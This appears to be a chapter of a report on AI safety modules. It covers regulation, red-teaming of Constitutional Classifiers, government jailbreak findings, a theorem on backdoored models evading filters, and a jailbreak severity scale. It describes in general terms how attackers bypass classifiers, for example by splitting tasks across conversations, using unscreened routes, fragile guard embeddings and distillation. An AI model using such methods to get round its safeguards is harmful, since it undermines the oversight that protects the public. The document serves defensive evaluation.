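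Sending flags to the customer works well if the problem is a stolen password or a rogue employee, but works badly if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag. If the system analyses each customer's logs separately, it could also miss an attack spread over accounts at several companies.

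Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic introduced retention to close a gap in detection, so it is temporarily accepting that gap for these customers.

A cloud host can also affect who gets looser safeguards, even though it doesn't write the AI developer's policy. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme normally requires human review of automated flags, which Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support. Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention.

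### Open weights

All these arrangements depend on the developer or a chosen partner running the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and leave the module out. The licence may require safeguards, but the developer can't see whether somebody has installed them or send an urgent update to every copy.

This is an advantage for a responsible company. It can choose its own guard, read the model's activations with a probe, set the threshold and keep every log on its own machines. Its customers don't gain the same control, because they have to use whatever module the company installs.

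Governments also lose their most direct power over the model. The order of 12 June cut off Fable 5's users within hours because Anthropic controlled access. A similar order could stop a company from publishing more copies of an open model, but it couldn't delete those already on private computers.

Open models also limit what a module on a closed model can achieve. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and reproduce the exploit. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of models in the Kimi K2 series. If someone can run such a model at home, blocking the same task on Fable 5 mainly inconveniences people who prefer Fable 5. The block is more useful for tasks that no open model can do.

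Attackers can also try to copy a closed model's capabilities into an open one by distillation, often through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic treats this as a safety risk because the attackers can then release those capabilities without adequate safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning.

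### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. The Act doesn't specifically require either to install a safety module, but a module can help both meet several of their duties.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A free and open-source licence removes some of the documentation duties, but not the duties for models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model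 therefore has to consider what will happen when people run it without a module.

Most deployer duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For these systems, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Anthropic keeps its copy for only 30 days, so a deployer can't rely on it.

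A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one takes on the provider's duties. Removing a safety module might count as a substantial modification, depending on how much the original assessment relied on the module. A product company should therefore get legal advice before switching off a safeguard in a high-risk system.

The Act gives people a limited right to contest what a system does. A person significantly affected by a deployer's decision can ask for an explanation if the decision relied on certain high-risk systems. A rejected job applicant might have this right, but a chemist whose homework question the system refuses to answer almost certainly doesn't.

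Transparency rules also cover text written by AI. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice on this subject and adds an invisible watermark to the output of models released after 2 August 2026. Regulators, fact-checkers and some other organisations can detect it with a tool. The watermark indicates only that Claude probably helped write a text, so Fable 5's users in June could not have learned from it that a safeguard had weakened the answer.

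### Central or local control

The best argument for central control is that an attacker needs only one weak operator. Suppose 20 companies offer the same model, each running its own module, and each has a 5% chance of setting it up badly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one module is weak is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

One weak module could give someone enough help with a biological weapon to cause a disaster, and the companies with good modules couldn't prevent it. The developer is also the only party that can see attacks across all its customers and update every module on the same day.

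But under central control, a mistake affects every user. The July 2026 classifier increased false positives for programmers everywhere, including those whose employers had no security concerns. A company that depends on one hosted model also needs a tested alternative, because the developer or a government can withdraw the model without warning. Anthropic's other models remained available in June, so a product that could switch to one of them could keep running.

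For milder harms, the argument from the weakest operator has much less force. If one company's chatbot tolerates insults, the harm mostly stays with that company's users. Services for crime writers, schoolchildren and poison-control centres need different rules, and their operators usually understand their users better than the model's developer does. Operators can also correct a mistake without waiting for the developer to make a change that suits every customer.

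Different parties can therefore hold different powers. The developer has the best claim to write the policy and set the threshold for severe harms, with exceptions for people it has verified. The product company should be able to add stricter rules for those harms and choose its own rules for milder ones. The customer can keep the logs if the developer's systems can still search them for attacks, but someone outside the customer's management should see evidence of the most serious misuse.

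Every user should know when a module has refused a request or changed the answer, even if the exact rule stays secret. Users also need a way to appeal to someone other than the team that set the threshold. Reviewing appeals would take much less work than the 30 hours a day needed to review every flag in the imaginary service. If one in ten of the 500 harmless users appealed, the reviews would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. Some attackers would appeal too, but a reviewer can ask anyone who appeals for evidence of who they are and why they need the answer.

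## Testing whether the module can be bypassed

A module that catches 95% of the harmful requests in a benchmark may stop far fewer than 95% of determined attackers, because they can try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 60. Real attackers also learn from their failures. The operator's main advantage is that 60 attempts would produce about 57 flags, which is a good reason to suspend an account.

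### Why modules fail

A module, especially a small guard, may understand less than the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic trained classifiers from five sizes of the same model series on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently stopped more attacks. The larger request classifiers also did better against kinds of attack absent from their training. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that one research team used the gap in understanding between filter and model to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

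A module can also miss an attack because it receives only part of the exchange. Per attempt, red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often in Anthropic's exchange classifier as in its older pair of separate classifiers. But the exchange classifier still doesn't receive the user's other conversations, so an attacker can divide a task among several conversations.

Guard models are language models too, and attackers can fool them directly. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested guards on three public datasets and found that their accuracy under attack was below 5%. Guessing would normally be much more accurate, so the attacks must have reversed almost every correct verdict. Lv and colleagues traced the problem to the guard's input embeddings, where the attack caused a shift that spread through the later layers.

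As a remedy, they insert small trainable adapters after the embeddings and at intervals through the guard, then train them briefly on attacks. The adapters have no effect until they are trained. The trained adapters raised accuracy under attack to 95% while adding less than 0.1% to the guard's parameters and 2% to its delay. But accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 8 percentage points. If accuracy on harmless requests fell by the same amount, the imaginary service would have 80,000 more false alarms a day. An operator would have to reset the threshold, then test the repaired guard against attackers who know about the adapters.

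An attacker can bypass the module by using any route to the model that it doesn't screen. A company might screen its website but forget an old mobile app or an internal test page, or check what users type but not the files an agent opens. Even if only 0.1% of normal traffic takes an unscreened route, an attacker can send every request that way.

The module can reach the right verdict and still fail because the surrounding software applies the verdict too late or skips the check when the module is slow. These causes need different repairs, and the logs of a successful attack usually help to tell them apart.

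| What the operator finds after a successful attack | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The module gives the request a low score but gives a plain version of it a high one | It didn't understand the request | Use a larger guard or a probe |
| The score rises when the module receives the whole conversation | It saw too little | Give it more of the exchange |
| A small change that keeps the meaning reverses the verdict | The guard itself is fragile | Retrain it on such changes |
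| The module has no record of the request | A route avoids it | Close the route or screen it |
| The module flagged the request, but the user got an answer | The software failed | Fix the software and retest it |

### A test procedure

An operator can test a module in six steps:

1. **Define success in advance.** Choose a set of harmful questions, decide how much detail makes an answer dangerous, and decide how many questions an attack must answer. The questions should be ones that a real attacker would need to ask.
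2. **Run each attack with the module on and off.** If an attack gets nothing useful from the unprotected model, its failure against the protected one is no evidence that the module works.
3. **Use adaptive tests.** Tell the testers how the module works and let them revise their attacks after each failure.
4. **Measure effort as well as success.** Record the hours, the number of attempts, the testers' experience and any automated tools they used.
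5. **Test the whole deployment.** Send attacks through every application and interface that customers use, including agent tools and the fallback model.
6. **Repeat the test after each update** to the module, the frozen model or the software between them.

Developers can run automated tests with every change, but they can end up tuning a module to those tests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular red-teaming by people as well. Using different kinds of data for training and testing reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues, for example, chose nine test sets that all differed from both the data used to train their probes and the data used to set the thresholds.

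If a module catches all 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a collection, it probably misses fewer than 0.3% of requests of that kind. One tester's 1,000 failed attempts to bypass it don't support a similar estimate, because the next tester may have a better idea and succeed at the first attempt. The number of different people and approaches therefore matters as much as the number of attempts.

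### The first red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic recruited testers for its first system through HackerOne, which runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and roughly 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Anthropic described the system's design to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

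The usual figure for this effort, "over 3,000 hours", is conservative. Anthropic's best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The company calibrated this estimate using the participants' own reports of their hours, which may have been too high.

An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. *Constitutional Classifiers* also applied a stricter standard, which required as much detail as that model's answer. No report met this standard on more than five questions, and the most successful participant met it on six across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on the software fault that let text through after a flag.

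This was a good result, but the prototype could not have been sold because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would be 440,000 requests a day in the imaginary service. The test shows that classifiers can resist a large group of motivated people if the operator accepts a very high rate of false alarms.

The results also show that success is hard to define. Anthropic used a language model to check each answer against a list of expected facts. The best attacks mostly exploited this scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts. Many high-scoring answers would therefore have helped an attacker less than their scores suggest. But participants got paid once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Anthropic paid out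 $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour of work, and a government or criminal group could spend far more.

The questions differed greatly in difficulty too. Four reports passed for the hardest question and more than 30 for the easiest. An operator who tested only one question could therefore conclude that the module was nearly useless or almost unbreakable, depending on the question.

Anthropic also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker who needs to complete many steps. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, the chance of getting all ten is

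$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next, and an attacker may find a missing step in a textbook. *Constitutional Classifiers* presents the calculation only as an illustration.

### With and without the classifiers

To find out how much each part of the system contributed, Anthropic's researchers replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against several versions of it:

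| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The low success rate in the first row is surprising, because that model had no safeguards. The researchers think that participants had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unrestricted model gave mostly harmless answers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 14% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 96%. Without the comparison to the unrestricted model, they might appear to have stopped 99.5% of attacks.

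The best-known figures come from an automated test of the later version, which was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened for chemical weapons and added few refusals of ordinary traffic. The test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods absent from the training data. The system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

No single method got answers to all ten questions. But a success rate just under 5% would still mean up to about 280 successful attempts, and an attacker needs only a few. Anthropic also chose the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in its own jailbreak collection, so the results could overstate how well the system would handle new attacks. Some attempts targeted classifier-guarded systems in general, but nobody had adapted them to this one.

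The two sets of results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few extra refusals had faced only automated tests. Anthropic hadn't shown that a single system could both withstand that much human attack and add few refusals.

### The 2026 system

The tests in Cunningham and colleagues' paper filled this gap, because people attacked systems that refused very little ordinary traffic. They used eight questions and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found different numbers of high-risk jailbreaks in the four systems:

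| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Four attacks achieved this against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one achieved it against the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

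There are too few findings to rank the newer systems reliably. If the final system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is better that the newer designs as a group improve on the oldest system. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate.

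The tests also differed in other ways. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. The systems didn't all protect the same model either. The changes to the programme should have made serious jailbreaks easier to find, so the lower rates are more impressive than they look, unless the new questions were harder.

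Cunningham and colleagues report that no single attack in the bounty programme got the cascade with two classifiers to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A failed bounty search shows only that the people who took part didn't find a jailbreak with the rewards and tools they had. Expert red-teamers might also be able to jailbreak the final system.

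Thirty hours is less than a working week. It is enough to discourage somebody who is just curious, but not an organised group, so the operator still needs to detect attackers during those hours. At the average rate in this test, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. If 5% of these were flagged, the operator would have 170 warnings about one account.

### What government testers have found

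Developers choose which tests of their own systems to publish, so results from outside testers are especially important. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tested each developer's safeguards together, including the model's own training, not just the separate modules.

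The institute also found that the best safeguards were becoming much harder to defeat. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Most people would probably take longer than the institute's specialists, although someone who copies a published jailbreak needs no research time.

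The protection depends heavily on the subject and the model. According to Davies, testers needed about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for some other kinds of harm, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't much more resistant, with capability scores explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits Davies's view that the improvement came from engineers' work on safeguards. Operators therefore shouldn't expect upgrading to a more capable model to improve protection.

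More recent tests of cybersecurity safeguards had similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking the final result. The operator doesn't know whether the repair works until somebody can run the old attack against the version customers use.

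According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. This is more serious than the result for Claude Opus 4, where Cunningham and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, because a jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities gives an attacker everything the module was meant to withhold. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

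OpenAI had also searched for jailbreaks automatically. Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on the search, equivalent to running 80 chips for a year. Few companies that build products on these models could afford this, so they depend on their supplier to test for attacks on the model itself. They can still test their own module and settings, and look for ways to bypass them.

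Attackers can automate the search too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of human effort a less reliable measure of safety, so testers should also report the number of attempts and the computation an attack needs. A limit on attempts per account can slow an attacker down even if each attempt takes almost no computation.

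Testing is still worth the expense. The UK AI Security Institute reports that joint red-teaming of biosecurity safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities for the developers to work on fixing, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Testers keep finding bypasses, which raises the question of whether a better filter could ever stop them all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't have such a filter. Their main result depends on these assumptions:

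- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers may have trained it by sending requests to the model, but it can't use the model's internal workings when it screens requests.
- The filter accepts nearly all ordinary requests, and these vary widely. Otherwise a filter could succeed by rejecting everything.
- Certain cryptographic puzzles exist that take a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

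Under these assumptions, for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful requests that no such filter can reliably distinguish from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers. For some models and some kinds of harm, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognise the harmful answers. They extend the argument to filters that rewrite requests, with a further assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

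The proof concerns a model that somebody has specially altered to cooperate with the attacker. It rules out a guarantee that would cover every possible model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch at MIT, that the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is already open to a jailbreak. The result is therefore narrower than Quanta Magazine's claim that filters like these will always have gaps that attackers can exploit.

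Ball and colleagues accept that their altered model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a reason to take the result seriously, but it does not show how often such attacks would work on an honestly trained model, and the evidence for that comes from red-teaming.

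The theorem matters most to operators who download a model from a source they don't trust. Somebody could have built hidden behaviour into the weights, and an external filter that uses little compute might never detect the requests that trigger it. A company using a model from a developer it trusts has less reason to worry about this, but it still can't treat such a filter's good test results as proof of safety.

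The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the operator would then have to make the filter itself safe, and could simply use it in place of the untrusted model. A cascade is still partly subject to the limit, because its powerful second check receives only what the low-compute first check passes on.

The theorem's assumptions don't cover probes, because probes use the results of the model's own computation. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters outside the model, and they argue that safety has to involve the model's internals. This is a reason to try probes, but it doesn't prove that any particular probe works. The probes for Gemini, for example, still missed many disguised attacks.

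### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

If developers can't prevent every bypass, they have to decide which ones to fix first. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
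| Breadth | It works only for a narrow purpose | It works for many different harmful tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many retries | It works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while the other two indicate how soon it could cause real harm. The bypass of Fable 5 reported that month would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak would score high on breadth, but it might be hard to use or find.

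Some scores will change over time. Discoverability can jump from low to high in a day if somebody publishes the technique. Capability gain tends to fall as open models improve, because more people can do the same task without a jailbreak. Developers should therefore rate a known jailbreak again when either happens, even if the jailbreak hasn't changed.

The June proposal gives no method for combining the four scores, and a simple average could be misleading. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 10. A jailbreak that helps experts build a weapon but is narrow, difficult and secret might score 10, 2, 2 and 2, for an average of 4. One that makes a model write slightly better phishing emails might score 2, 4, 9 and 9, for an average of 6. The average would rank the phishing jailbreak first, although the weapon jailbreak could lead to many deaths if one capable group found it. A very high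 capability gain should therefore require an urgent response whatever the other scores are.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

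A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks would help operators decide whether to raise an alarm, tighten a threshold or wait for the next scheduled update, and help governments judge whether a finding justifies suspending a model. But developers have an incentive to rate jailbreaks of their own products as minor, and people who report jailbreaks may earn more money or attention if they seem severe. So for the most serious reports, someone with no stake in the result should repeat the attack and assign the scores.
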